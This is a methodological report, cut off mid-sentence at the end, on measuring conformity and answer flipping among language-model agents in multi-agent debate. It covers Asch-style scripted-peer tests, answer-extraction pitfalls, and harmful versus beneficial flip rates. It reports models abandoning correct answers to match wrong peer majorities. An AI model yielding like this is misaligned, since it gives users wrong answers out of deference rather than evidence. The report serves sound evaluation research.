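# Measuring conformity, answer flipping and diversity collapse in discussions among language-model agents

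## What happens in a discussion between model agents, and what is recorded

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of the same model, each answer the same question. The program running the discussion then shows every participant what the others wrote and asks for a new answer. After a few rounds, a vote decides the group's answer. Developers hope the participants will catch one another's mistakes. Some use the procedure to get better answers to exam-style questions, and others use it as a panel of judges, for instance to decide whether a piece of code works.

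An agent here is one instance of a language model taking part in a discussion, with its own prompt and its own record of answers. Agents usually end up agreeing. An agent that changes its answer may have read a better argument than its own, copied what most of the others wrote, or changed only because it had to answer a second time, which language models do surprisingly often. To tell these causes apart, we first need to know exactly what happens in each round.

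### The protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that later experiments build on. In round 0, each agent sees only the question and writes a reply, normally some reasoning followed by an answer. In round 1, the program adds the other agents' replies to each agent's prompt, introduces them as solutions from other agents, and asks for an updated response. The program repeats this step with the latest replies for a preset number of rounds. The group's answer is decided by a majority vote over the agents' last answers.

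In one of their examples, two agents work out the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent initially answers 225 and the second answers 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's working, the first changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

Papers number the rounds differently. The worked examples of Du and colleagues count the solitary answers as round 1. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) follows the same protocol but counts them as round 0, so anyone comparing "two rounds" across papers has to check where each count starts. This report counts from zero.

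Some notation helps. Let $N$ agents discuss a question $q$ over rounds $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the full reply of agent $i$ in round $t$, $a_{i,t}$ for the answer in that reply, and $a^*$ for the correct answer. If $M_i$ is the model behind agent $i$, then

$$r_{i,0} \sim M_i(q), \qquad r_{i,t} \sim M_i\big(q,\; r_{i,t-1},\; \{r_{j,t-1} : j \neq i\}\big) \quad \text{for } t \geq 1.$$

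An agent's new reply depends on the question, its own previous reply and everyone else's previous replies. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its reply from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The group's answer is the most frequent value among $a_{1,T}, \dots, a_{N,T}$. Papers call this a majority vote even when the winning answer has less than half the votes. The experimenter needs to set a rule for ties beforehand. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treat a vote on the round-0 answers as the special case $T = 0$, where the discussion stops before the agents read each other's replies.

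All agents update at the same time. In round $t$, each agent sees the replies from round $t-1$ but none from round $t$, so two agents who disagree can swap answers and still disagree. Choi and colleagues also tested a sparse arrangement, in which an agent reads only some of its peers' replies, and a centralized one, in which a single agent gathers the replies and writes the update. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) showed each of seven judges the verdicts of its six peers, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, and removed the names and shuffled the order so that no judge could favour a particular peer. The record should include these choices because they determine what an agent could have been responding to.

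A usable log holds, for every agent and every round, the exact prompt, the full reply and the answer extracted from it, together with the model version and its settings. It should record an agent's stated agreement in a separate column from its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions. At each turn, an agent stated how far it agreed with the previous reply and which answer option it now held. Agents instructed to be friendly reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies, depending on the committee; agents instructed to be hostile did so in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent. Yet in every committee, agents' final options matched their initial ones in more than nine comparisons out of ten. Counting phrases like "I agree" in these transcripts would mostly have measured the effect of the tone instruction.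 Opinion questions have no correct answer to converge on, so agents may well change their answers more on arithmetic, but their stated agreement can still differ from what their answers show.

### Scripted peers

The protocol above is a free discussion, in which every agent writes its own replies. Much of the research on conformity instead uses a staged test, where one model answers after reading replies that the experimenter wrote for its peers. This design comes from a psychology experiment with people.

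Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to call out, one after another, which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one of the students were in on the experiment. On 12 of the 18 comparisons these accomplices gave the same wrong answer, and the remaining student, who sat next to last, heard nearly all of them before giving his own. Across the 123 students tested this way, 36.8 per cent of the answers on those 12 comparisons were wrong. In a control group of 37 students who wrote down their judgments alone, the figure was below 1 per cent, so Asch could attribute the errors to the majority's influence. About a quarter of the students tested with accomplices never erred. The effect has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test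 in Bern with five accomplices and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) applied the design to language models. A model first answered a set of hard reasoning questions alone, then answered them again after six scripted agents had all given a wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone and wrong after seeing the agents' answers. It was 24.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 10.0 per cent for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 95.3 per cent for the small Qwen2-7B. This definition can overstate conformity because it counts any wrong answer, including one that no agent gave, and includes questions the model would have got wrong on a second attempt even without the agents.

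Repeating each question addresses the second of these weaknesses. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose the missing word in a sentence. Each model answered a hundred times alone and a hundred times after seeing a list of invented participants who had all picked the word it chose less often. When the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, the word's share of answers rose by 22 percentage points with one invented participant and by 49 with ten. When that word would have given the sentence quite a different meaning, models whose options included their own preferred word did not change their answers.

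In the staged test, the experimenter controls what the peers assert, how many of them there are and whether they are right. The test measures the rate of response to a particular script, not how often agents left to themselves would produce that script. Six unanimous peers with the same wrong answer may be rare in practice, or common on questions where every copy of a model tends to make the same mistake. Scripted peers also never reply, whereas agents in free discussion influence one another, and by round 2 their messages depend partly on what happened in round 1.

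### Informational and normative influence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two of the reasons people go along with a group. Informational influence is accepting what someone else says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, roughly out of a wish to fit in.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment reduced normative influence while leaving much of the informational influence in place. Some students judged lines face to face with accomplices, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the judgments of three fellow students. Out of a possible 24 errors in the accomplices' direction, students who had not written down their judgments beforehand made an average of 7.08 face to face and 5.92 behind the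 partitions. When the experimenters told the partitioned students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average more than doubled, to 12.47. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the influence that remained in the anonymous setting to information. They remarked that a person might also change a judgment because a measuring or computing machine disagreed with it, which could hardly be called normative influence.

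When language models are the ones being influenced, "informational" and "normative" describe patterns of response to different prompts. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a meeting room, after reading that some colleagues preferred the other fruit. The prompts differed in one sentence, which made the ballot either secret or open, with names attached. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was open. This difference resembles normative influence, but it does not establish that the models wanted approval, since a system trained on human writing could reproduce how people vote in public without any stake in the result. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use both terms for their own settings but state that they do so only as labels, and do not claim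 that a model feels social pressure.

### A five-agent log

In an invented example used from here on, five agents answer an arithmetic question and then answer it again in two later rounds. The correct answer is 12, so $N = 5$, $T = 2$ and $a^* = 12$. The last column shows a solo run, a control in which the same agents answer over the same rounds without seeing any other agent's responses. Each agent gives the same answer in both later rounds of the solo run.

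| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Asked again alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The discussion begins with a tie between 12 and 15 and ends with every agent on 15, which is wrong. No single measurement is enough to show that the agents talked each other into this mistake, though four seem to support that explanation.

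A count of changed answers can overstate conformity, because agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone. Agents 2 and 5 change in round 1 and agent 1 in round 2, which makes three changes among five agents, but agent 2 also moves from 12 to 15 when it is shown no other answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider alone. The answer changed in 37 per cent of cases. Asch could nearly ignore his baseline because people judging lines alone almost never err, but with language models the baseline can be a large part of the result. Hao and colleagues therefore reserve the term "strict conformity" for an agent that keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees the peers' answers.

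One could also ask which agents moved toward which others. Agent 5 switches from 18 to 15, the answer of agents 3 and 4, so they may have persuaded it, but the log doesn't show how much each contributed. Agent 2 also reached 15 on its own, which suggests that 15 is an easy mistake to make on this question and that agent 5 may have made it independently. The answer an agent switches to is even weaker evidence of persuasion when few answers are possible. In Shu's experiment, 96.3 per cent of changed verdicts went to the side that most of the displayed peers had taken, but the judges could only call a piece of code correct or incorrect, so any judge in the minority that changed its verdict joined the majority, whatever its reason.

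The spread of answers is a third candidate. The group goes from three different answers to two and then to one, and its answer entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the options, falls to zero. Agents working alone also converge, though less, with the answer 15 going from two supporters to three. Shu found the same pattern on a larger scale. One round of discussion raised the share of code samples with a unanimous verdict from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than a point. In a matched comparison, asking the judges to look again without any peer input reproduced 79.6 per cent of the rise.

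The last quantity is the number of rounds the group took to agree, which was two here. Du and colleagues found they could lengthen a debate by wording the prompt so that agents held more stubbornly to their own solutions, so this number depends on the instructions as well as the agents. Five agents could also reach unanimity in two rounds by drifting separately toward the same error, but in this solo run they do not, since agent 1 stays at 12 and agent 5 at 18. This contrast is the first sign in the log that reading the other agents' responses made a difference, though with one run of five agents it could still be luck.

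## Turning replies into recorded answers without creating false flips

The five-agent log contains only numbers, but agents write paragraphs. Answer extraction, the step that turns each free-text reply into a recorded answer, is usually done by a short program that nobody checks again. On an ordinary benchmark, a misread reply loses the model one mark, but in a discussion log it looks like a change of mind, because the analysis compares each answer with the previous one.

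Suppose agent 1, which answered 12 in round 0, writes in round 1: "Agents 3 and 4 forgot the discount. The answer is 12.0, not 15." It has kept its answer, but the answer recorded in the log depends on the extraction rule.

| Extraction rule | Recorded answer | Apparent event |
|---|---|---|
| Number after "the answer is", compared as a number | 12 | none |
| Number after "the answer is", compared as text | 12.0 | harmful flip |
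| Last number in the reply | 15 | harmful flip to the answer of agents 3 and 4 |
| Number after "Final answer:" | nothing found | depends on how the log treats missing answers |

Comparing answers as text also distorts group measures. If agent 1 had written "12" in round 0 and agent 2 had written "12.0", the comparison would count four different answers instead of three, and 15 would win the first vote outright instead of tying with 12.

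### Four ways to read an answer

Most experiments extract the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern for text such as "the answer is" followed by a letter or number. Patterns take little compute and give the same result every time, but they only match wordings the programmer thought of, so programs try several in turn. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of one model debated multiple-choice questions. The extraction program looks first for "Final Answer:" and a letter, then for looser phrases, then for an option letter standing alone, and finally takes the last valid letter in the reply. If the reply ends by explaining why option C is wrong, that last rule can return C.

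A pattern also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a public script for scoring maths problems in eleven languages. The script deletes commas, treats a full stop as the decimal point and strips trailing zeros, so the French "2.000" (two thousand) becomes 2 and "12,00" (twelve) becomes 1200. Allowing for French number formats raised GPT-5's French score by about ten points. Errors this serious are rare in English-language discussions, but "12", "12.0" and "$12" should still be recorded as the same answer.

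A second language model can extract the answer from the reply instead. This handles unexpected wording but can fail when a reply corrects itself. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, includes an audit of 100 such extractions. GPT-4o flagged five as unfaithful, and a human reviewer confirmed one clear error, in which the extractor missed a revision partway through the reply. Three more flagged replies contradicted themselves, so the reviewer accepted the extracted answers as reasonable. This error rate is low, but it may be higher in discussions, where agents are asked to reconsider and so probably revise their answers mid-reply more often than a model taking a logic test. It is also safer to give the extractor only the question, the options and a single reply, because including the correct answer or the agent's previous answer may bias the extraction.

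The third option is a small trained classifier. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 210-million-parameter model that is given a question, a reply and the correct answer, and classifies the reply as right or wrong. It takes about 200 milliseconds per reply on a laptop processor. It agreed with the reference labels 97.7 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions, against 88.8 per cent for pattern matching, and 93.9 per cent of the time on open-form maths, against 87.3 per cent. The reference labels came from a larger model, which human annotators agreed with on 97.5 per cent of a sample.

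The classifier is an excellent tool for measuring accuracy, but it only outputs "correct" or "wrong", so it cannot detect a change from one wrong answer to another. In the five-agent log, it would catch agents 1 and 2 moving from 12 to 15 but miss agent 5 moving from 18 to 15, the change that most resembles peer adoption. Running the classifier once for each candidate answer, with that answer in place of the correct one, could detect such changes, but its accuracy in that use would need a separate check.

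The last method reads the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D at the point where the answer letter belongs, and records the most probable letter instead of the written answer. This always yields an answer and shows how close the runner-up was, but it requires a fixed list of options and a model whose probabilities are accessible. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) cites earlier work in which such readings changed with the phrasing of the prompt and differed from the answers that models wrote out in full. When two letters are nearly tied, a trivial difference between prompts can change which comes first, and the log records a flip. Peers also react to what an agent wrote, so the written answer is normally the one to record, with the probabilities kept beside it.

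### The arithmetic of false flips

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of replies that the extractor misreads, and suppose that misreadings are independent of one another. The chance that a before-and-after pair contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2,$$

which is 5.9 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 3 per cent. If the agent really kept its answer, nearly every such pair shows a false flip; the exception is a pair misread the same way twice. Suppose agents truly change their answers in 10 per cent of pairs. The log will then show flips in about 15 per cent, and a third of the recorded flips will be false.

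A misreading in a middle round creates two false flips, one away from the agent's answer and one back. An agent whose recorded answers are 12, 15 and 12 may have wavered, but the reply recorded as 15 is the first one to reread. Misreadings can also hide agreement. At the same 3 per cent misreading rate, a group of five that agrees has a 14 per cent chance of appearing to disagree in any one round, so the measured convergence time is too long.

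Treating extraction errors as independent across rounds is a simplification. A model that makes the same formatting mistake in every round may be marked wrong without producing a single false flip. An error rate that changes between rounds is worse, because a solo run removes false flips only if the extractor misreads solo and discussion replies equally often. Replies written after reading peers' answers tend to be longer and to go through several candidate answers. If the extractor misreads 3 per cent of round-0 replies and of solo replies, but 8 per cent of round-1 discussion replies, misreadings affect 10.8 per cent of discussion pairs and 5.9 per cent of solo pairs. The gap of nearly five percentage points would look like peer influence.

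The last-number rule's errors also tend to overstate conformity, because the stray numbers in a discussion reply are often peers' answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built an extractor that looks first for a boxed answer, then for an explicit marker, then in code blocks, and finally at the last line. It found an answer in 98.7 per cent of replies, and it checks that the extracted answer is not just an echo of the input. A discussion study cannot simply reject echoes, because an agent that has adopted a peer's answer will also repeat it. However, replies in which a late fallback rule returned a peer's answer are worth checking by hand.

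### Measured failure rates

Failure rates for answer extraction vary too much between models and tasks for any single figure to apply generally. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. On multiple-choice questions, searching for that pattern found an answer in nearly every reply from many of the medium-sized and large models. On open-form maths, it failed on over 60 per cent of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20 per cent of those from Qwen-3 32B.

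Pattern-based scoring changed a model's measured accuracy, and replies with no extractable answer were only one cause. The table gives the change from each cause in percentage points.

| Model | Task | No answer found | Answer found but wrongly compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | multiple choice | −0.9 | −22.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | open-form maths | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 |
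| Gemma-3 27B | open-form maths | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | open-form maths | −2.6 | −7.7 |

Almost none of Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice replies were counted as unreadable, yet the comparison step lowered its score by 23 points, so that count would not have revealed the problem. For the same reason, using the classifier only when the pattern finds no answer helps little. On multiple choice, this raised agreement with the reference labels from 88.8 to 90.5 per cent, while using the classifier on every reply raised it to 97.7 per cent.

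A high success rate in extracting answers can also include guesses. Nowak and colleagues asked 13 open models to write out the full text of the option they chose on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, and recorded which of four rules extracted each answer. The first rule, which looks for "answer is", extracted over 95 per cent of answers for ten of the models and 99.75 per cent for the best. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it extracted 72.75 per cent, and 17.09 per cent were left to the last rule, which matches the reply's final sentence to the most similar option. These guesses count as successes, so the table lists a failure rate of 0.00 per cent for that model.

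In debates, how often answers can be extracted also depends on the stage of the discussion. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate questions after some agents had read a false passage. In their largest set of debates, the extractor failed on 13.6 to 19.2 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's turn-by-turn answers, since agents often stated no final answer in an intermediate turn. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the range was 19 to 26 per cent on two of the three benchmarks. In a smaller set of debates, at most 1.5 per cent of GLM's final answers were unreadable. Following the same agents from turn to turn would therefore have left many more missing answers than analysing final answers alone.

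Initial answers can also be missing more often than final ones. In the audit by Li and colleagues, 8.8 per cent of DeepSeek-v4-flash's logged replies lacked an answer. The initial answer was missing in 41 debates and the final answer in 17.

Older results show how much the requested format can affect parsing failures. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that Claude 3 Haiku's replies to school maths problems failed to parse 60 per cent of the time in JSON but never in YAML, both common data formats. On medical diagnoses, almost none failed in JSON but 87 per cent did in YAML. That model is long out of date, but the study also found that strict formats lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning when forced to write JSON. Because a format instruction can change the answer as well as whether it can be parsed,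 it should be identical in every round and in the solo run.

### When no answer can be found

Some replies contain no answer, so better extraction patterns cannot recover one. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), most answers logged as unknown were blank replies or reasoning that never reached an answer, and format failures were fairly rare. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agents whose answer was unknown in one round also had an unknown answer in the next 89.3 per cent of the time. Missing answers are therefore concentrated in particular agents and questions, and dropping them leaves an unrepresentative sample.

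The worst way to handle an unreadable reply is to pick an option at random, as some benchmark programs do when their patterns don't match any answer in the text. If an agent keeps its answer but writes one unreadable reply, it then appears to flip with probability $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. That is 75% with four options and 90% with ten. Some of these random answers will match a peer's and count as adoption. The program also reports no failures, because it always returns an option.

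Other ways of handling missing answers work for one measure but distort another. Becker and colleagues score unreadable answers as wrong, which is defensible when measuring accuracy. If flips were counted this way, a correct agent that skipped its answer in one middle turn would be recorded as making a harmful flip and then a beneficial one. The rule also had a side effect on accuracy, because an unreadable final answer is a lost vote. Becker and colleagues give this as the reason GLM groups that voted never beat groups that took the last speaker's answer in the largest set of debates. Li and colleagues leave missing answers out of the majority vote, which can leave a group of three with two votes and a tie. Carrying forward an agent's previous answer hides any real change.

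*From Debate to Decision* (2026) replaces a missing answer with equal probability on every option. This made little difference to its combined forecasts because only 764 of 99,744 replies were unreadable. But the unreadable share ranged from 0.02 per cent for Claude Haiku to 2.05 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and in a mixed group that gap could make one model seem to change its answers more often than another.

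For flips, the sound choice is to treat "no answer" as its own category, as the answer extractor *xFinder* (2024) did. A study can then compute the flip rate over pairs in which both answers are readable and report how many pairs that leaves out. Counting every excluded pair first as a flip and then as no flip gives upper and lower bounds on the rate. If 8 per cent of pairs have a missing answer and 10 per cent of the rest are flips, the true rate lies between 9.2 and 17.2 per cent, assuming the readable answers were recorded correctly. A difference between two models that is smaller than this 8-point range may come entirely from the missing answers.

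### Opinions on a scale

Replies to contested questions often contain no letter or number to extract, so the extractor has to judge how strongly the text leans to one side. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), a study of how discussion narrows the range of opinion among 25 agents, uses the model Gemma-2-9B-it as its scorer. The scorer receives the topic, what "for" and "against" mean, and one text, with no information about the text's author. It must quote the phrase that shows the position and then choose one of seven labels from "strongly against" to "strongly for".

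To validate it, one of the researchers labelled 1,473 texts by hand. The weighted kappa was 0.777, ranging from 0.652 for texts by Qwen to 0.826 for those by Mistral. This statistic gives partial credit for near misses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. The two labels were identical for 61.8 per cent of texts and at most one step apart for 92.5 per cent. Because only one person labelled the texts, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement would also occur between two people.

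This is reasonably good for measuring how spread out a group's opinions are, but much too coarse for counting flips. If the scorer's errors were independent from round to round, an agent whose opinion never changed would get different labels in two rounds about half the time. Agents repeat their own phrases, so many errors will repeat too, but counting only changes of side or moves of at least two steps is still safer.

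The errors also tend toward the extremes, with the scorer choosing the more extreme label in 391 of the 562 disagreements, usually by one step. Suppose a group is split between "moderately for" and "moderately against", at $+\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ on a scale from −1 to +1. If the scorer reads both camps as "strongly", the measured distance between them grows from 1.33 to 2. Once everyone has moved to the same side, the same error adds no distance, so the loss of diversity would look larger than it was.

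### Checking the extraction

The first step is to log the extracted string, the normalised answer and the rule that produced it next to each reply. Unreadable replies need their own category, with the reason recorded: blank, cut off at the length limit, reasoning without an answer, or several conflicting answers. Researchers can then rerun the analysis under another rule without paying for new replies.

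The next step is to read a sample of replies by hand from every round, separately for the discussion and the solo run. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared patterns and model readers with human judgment on 1,200 replies, 100 for each combination of three models and four benchmarks. Its annotators marked only whether a reply matched the correct answer. In a study of flips, annotators should write down the answer itself, without seeing the extractor's output or the agent's other rounds. The sample needs to be fairly large, because three errors in 100 replies are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. Distinguishing a rate of 3 per cent from one of 8 per cent takes about 300 replies per round. It also helps to reread both replies behind as many recorded flips as possible, because false flips make up a much larger share of recorded flips than misreadings do of all replies.

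Finally, researchers should recompute every main result with a second extractor. Li and colleagues did this by removing their last-valid-letter rule. The stricter extractor could assign a majority answer at both the start and the end in only 957 of 1,620 debates. In 55 of those 957 (5.75 per cent), it changed whether the majority counted as right or wrong at the start or the end. In their full set of 6,925 debates, discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one 253 times, under 4 per cent. The two sets differ, but a change of extraction rule that can relabel nearly 6 per cent of debates matters a lot when the event being measured is that rare.

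Fadel and colleagues used a scorer to read the replies and also had each agent declare its own label, which no other agent saw. With either method, groups ended less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. The choice of method did affect whether a difference between two ways of connecting the agents was statistically significant ($p = 0.022$ with the scorer, $p = 0.11$ with the declared labels).

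## Counting flips and their direction

Once every reply has a recorded answer, the quickest summary of a discussion is its flip rate, the share of agents whose answer differs between two rounds. This rate counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike, so two groups can both have a flip rate of 30 per cent when one is correcting errors and the other is abandoning correct answers. The log and the correct answers are enough to distinguish the two cases. Choosing a denominator is harder, and researchers who disagree about whether discussion misleads agents more than it corrects them often use different denominators.

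### The transition table

Pick two rounds and sort the agents by whether each was correct in the earlier round and in the later one. An agent that is wrong both times may have kept its answer or moved to a different wrong one, so the table needs an extra column. For the five-agent log, comparing round 0 with round 2 gives:

| Round 0 answer | Correct in round 2 | Wrong in round 2, same answer | Wrong in round 2, new answer | Agents |
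|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | impossible | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Let $n_C$ and $n_W$ be the numbers of agents that start correct and wrong. Let $n_{CW}$ be the number that go from correct to wrong, $n_{WC}$ the number that go from wrong to correct, and $n_{WW'}$ the number that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{CW}+n_{WC}+n_{WW'}}{n_C+n_W}, \qquad h = \frac{n_{CW}}{n_C}, \qquad b = \frac{n_{WC}}{n_W},$$

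where $h$ is the harmful rate and $b$ the beneficial rate. In the example, the flip rate is 3/5, or 60 per cent. The harmful rate is 2/2, or 100 per cent, and the beneficial rate is 0/3.

The two directional rates have different denominators because only an agent that starts correct can make a harmful flip, and only one that starts wrong can make a beneficial flip. Dividing harmful flips by all five agents would give 40 per cent. By that measure, a group that began with few correct answers would look resistant to bad influence because few of its agents could make a harmful flip. The names of these rates vary between papers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), for instance, uses "recovery rate" for the share of wrong answers that agents correct.

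The flip rates also depend on which rounds are compared. Comparing each round with the next gives ten before-and-after pairs in the same log, and three of them are flips, so the flip rate is 30 per cent. Two of the three pairs that start from a correct answer end wrong, so the harmful rate is 67 per cent. None of the seven that start wrong end correct, so the beneficial rate is 0/7. An agent that answers 12, 15, 12 makes two flips when each round is compared with the next, but none when only the first and last rounds are compared. The first-to-last comparison measures the net effect of the discussion, while the round-by-round comparison shows when answers changed.

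Agent 5's move from 18 to 15 does not change accuracy, but such a move can decide the outcome. If agents 1 and 2 had both kept 12, agent 5 would have turned a tie into a three-to-two vote for the wrong answer, while the share of correct agents stayed at 40 per cent. Wrong-to-wrong changes are also common. When Hao and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4o to reconsider alone, 744 of the 1,923 changed answers went from one wrong option to another, 727 went from wrong to correct, and 452 went from correct to wrong.

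### Why starting accuracy matters

A low harmful rate and a high beneficial rate do not guarantee that accuracy rises. If a share $p$ of the agents start correct, the share correct afterwards is $p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)b$, so the change is

$$p' - p = (1-p)\,b - p\,h.$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in round 0 and 900 are correct. With a harmful rate of 5 per cent, 45 correct answers become wrong. With a beneficial rate of 30 per cent, 30 of the 100 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent, even though wrong answers were six times as likely to become correct as correct answers were to become wrong. If the model had started with 500 correct answers, the same rates would have corrected 150 answers and lost 25, raising accuracy from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

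At 90 per cent starting accuracy, the beneficial rate has to be more than nine times the harmful rate for discussion to raise average accuracy. If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at $b/(b+h)$, about 86 per cent here, from any starting point. Real rates shift as the peers' answers change, so this value helps show which way accuracy will drift but is a poor forecast of where it will end.

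The same arithmetic limits any single number that compares the two rates. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), which proposes a form of debate where agents give targeted advice on specific claims by their peers, uses one such number, correction preference lift. It compares agents' tendency to correct a wrong answer with their tendency to overturn a correct one. It rose in all six matched comparisons with other forms of debate, which is good evidence that the agents became more selective about what they changed. But it can improve while accuracy falls if most agents were right to begin with, so papers should report the starting accuracy alongside it.

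### More harmful flips than beneficial ones

Counts can mislead in the opposite way. Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using either three copies of one model or a mixture. They sampled 100 questions each from CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems), ran two rounds of debate after the initial answers, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Most agents that began with a wrong answer still had one at the end. Among all the agents that changed their answers, more went from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct.

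The difference between those two counts equals the change in the number of correct individual answers, so the finding is a more detailed way of saying that the agents' average accuracy fell. It does not show that a correct agent is easier to mislead than a wrong one is to correct. GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly on its own, so it began with nearly five correct answers for every wrong one. If its harmful and beneficial rates were equal, harmful flips would outnumber beneficial ones by that same ratio. Mistral-7B got 34 per cent right on the same benchmark, so equal rates would produce about twice as many beneficial flips as harmful ones. A surplus of harmful flips from that model would be much stronger evidence that correct agents are easier to sway.

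Wynn and colleagues also plotted how often agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one against the number of peers who had agreed with the correct answer. The rate was highest when no peer agreed and fell as support grew. The pattern varied a lot between models and tasks. On GSM8K, for example, Llama made these harmful flips far more often than either GPT-4o-mini or Mistral. Wynn and colleagues interpret the overall trend as evidence of social influence, which is plausible, but agreement among peers also depends on the question. If only one agent gives the correct answer, the question is probably hard and the agent may have been partly lucky. It could then easily get the question wrong on a second attempt, even without peers.

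### BenchForm's conformity and independence rates

Fixed formulas for directional rates appeared in early 2025 with BenchForm, the benchmark Weng and colleagues built around scripted peers. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions, and they tested eleven models on it. Let $Q^R_{+}$ and $Q^R_{-}$ be the sets of questions a model answers correctly and wrongly when asked alone, and let $Q^P_{+}$ and $Q^P_{-}$ be the same sets under a script $P$ of peer replies. The conformity rate is

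$$CR^P = \frac{|Q^P_{-} \cap Q^R_{+}|}{|Q^R_{+}|},$$

which is the harmful rate. When the scripted peers all give the correct answer, the formula is turned round:

$$CR^C = \frac{|Q^C_{+} \cap Q^R_{-}|}{|Q^R_{-}|}.$$

This is the beneficial rate, so a high "conformity rate" is good news under one script and bad news under another.

In two longer scripts, the peers answer several questions before the final one. In the Trust script, they answer the earlier questions correctly and then all give the same wrong answer to the last one. In the Doubt script, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The table gives the conformity rates in per cent for seven of the eleven models, all released in 2024 and since superseded.

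| Model | Correct peers (beneficial) | Wrong peers (harmful) | Trust (harmful) | Doubt (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9 | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

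Qwen2-7B gave its peers' answer almost regardless of whether that answer was right. Six of the seven models were more likely to correct a wrong answer when their peers were right than to abandon a correct answer when their peers were wrong.

Under the Doubt script, the peers answer the scored question correctly, so a model that loses its correct answer has moved away from them. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 91.2 per cent of the questions it could answer alone. These flips are harmful, but none of them can be peer adoption, so calling the figure a conformity rate is misleading. Qwen2-7B has the lowest rate in the Doubt column, probably because it copies its peers, who are correct here.

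BenchForm's independence rate is the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model also answers correctly under both longer scripts:

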